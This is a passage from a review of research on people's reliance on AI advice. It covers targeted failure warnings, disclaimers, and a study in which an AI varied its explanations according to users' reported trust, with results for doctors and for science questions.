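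More specific warnings can help. The review describes a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. The descriptions helped them detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in all three subject areas tested. An airline, for example, might warn customers that its chatbot often gets baggage rules wrong for flights run by partner airlines, so they could check those answers and accept the rest. The company would first have to find out where its chatbot fails. Blanchard and colleagues also note that there is still little evidence on such warnings.

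Bo and colleagues tested several measures, including a disclaimer, on law school questions and numerical estimates. According to Palod and colleagues, the measures reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance (following good advice and rejecting bad advice). We would expect this result if people became more sceptical of advice but no better at judging it.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

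A measure that makes everyone more sceptical is little use to people who already trust the AI too little. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) therefore tested an AI that changed its explanations as people's trust rose and fell. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and chose again. They then saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

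Doctors' trust ratings predicted whether they then accepted the AI's diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Most of the experiments used a simulated AI. When a person's trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation in favour of its answer, which led people to reject fewer right answers. When trust was above 8, it gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong, which led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy at those moments in all the settings tested, though not every improvement with the favourable explanations was statistically significant.

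Showing the same kind of explanation every time worked less well. The doctors became less accurate when they always saw favourable explanations. Always giving reasons for doubt made people less accurate when their trust was high and the AI was overconfident. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may stop examining such reasons closely if they always appear.

The researchers repeated the test on science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group. The table covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's.

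| | Same behaviour throughout | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This measure helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When trust was either low or high, the gap between the share of right answers they accepted and the share of wrong ones grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. To find counterarguments, the system ran the model ten times on each question and, if any run reached the other answer, showed the reasoning from one of those runs. Trusting users therefore saw a counterargument only when the model had been inconsistent. This may explain part of the improvement, because inconsistency is itself a sign that the answer may be wrong.

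When people saw a favourable explanation from the simulated AI, they had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, and this extra time may also have helped. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause with no explanation reduced over-reliance among people with high trust. A message claiming that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust.

These experiments differed from most chatbot use in two ways. People saw the correct answer after every question, and Jones and colleagues found that a model's track record affected its influence only when people received such feedback. Participants also reported their trust after each problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, their best method's estimates correlated only moderately with the reported ratings (0.51), and none of their methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust. An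 assistant that mistook a distrustful user for a trusting one could give them more reasons to reject a right answer.
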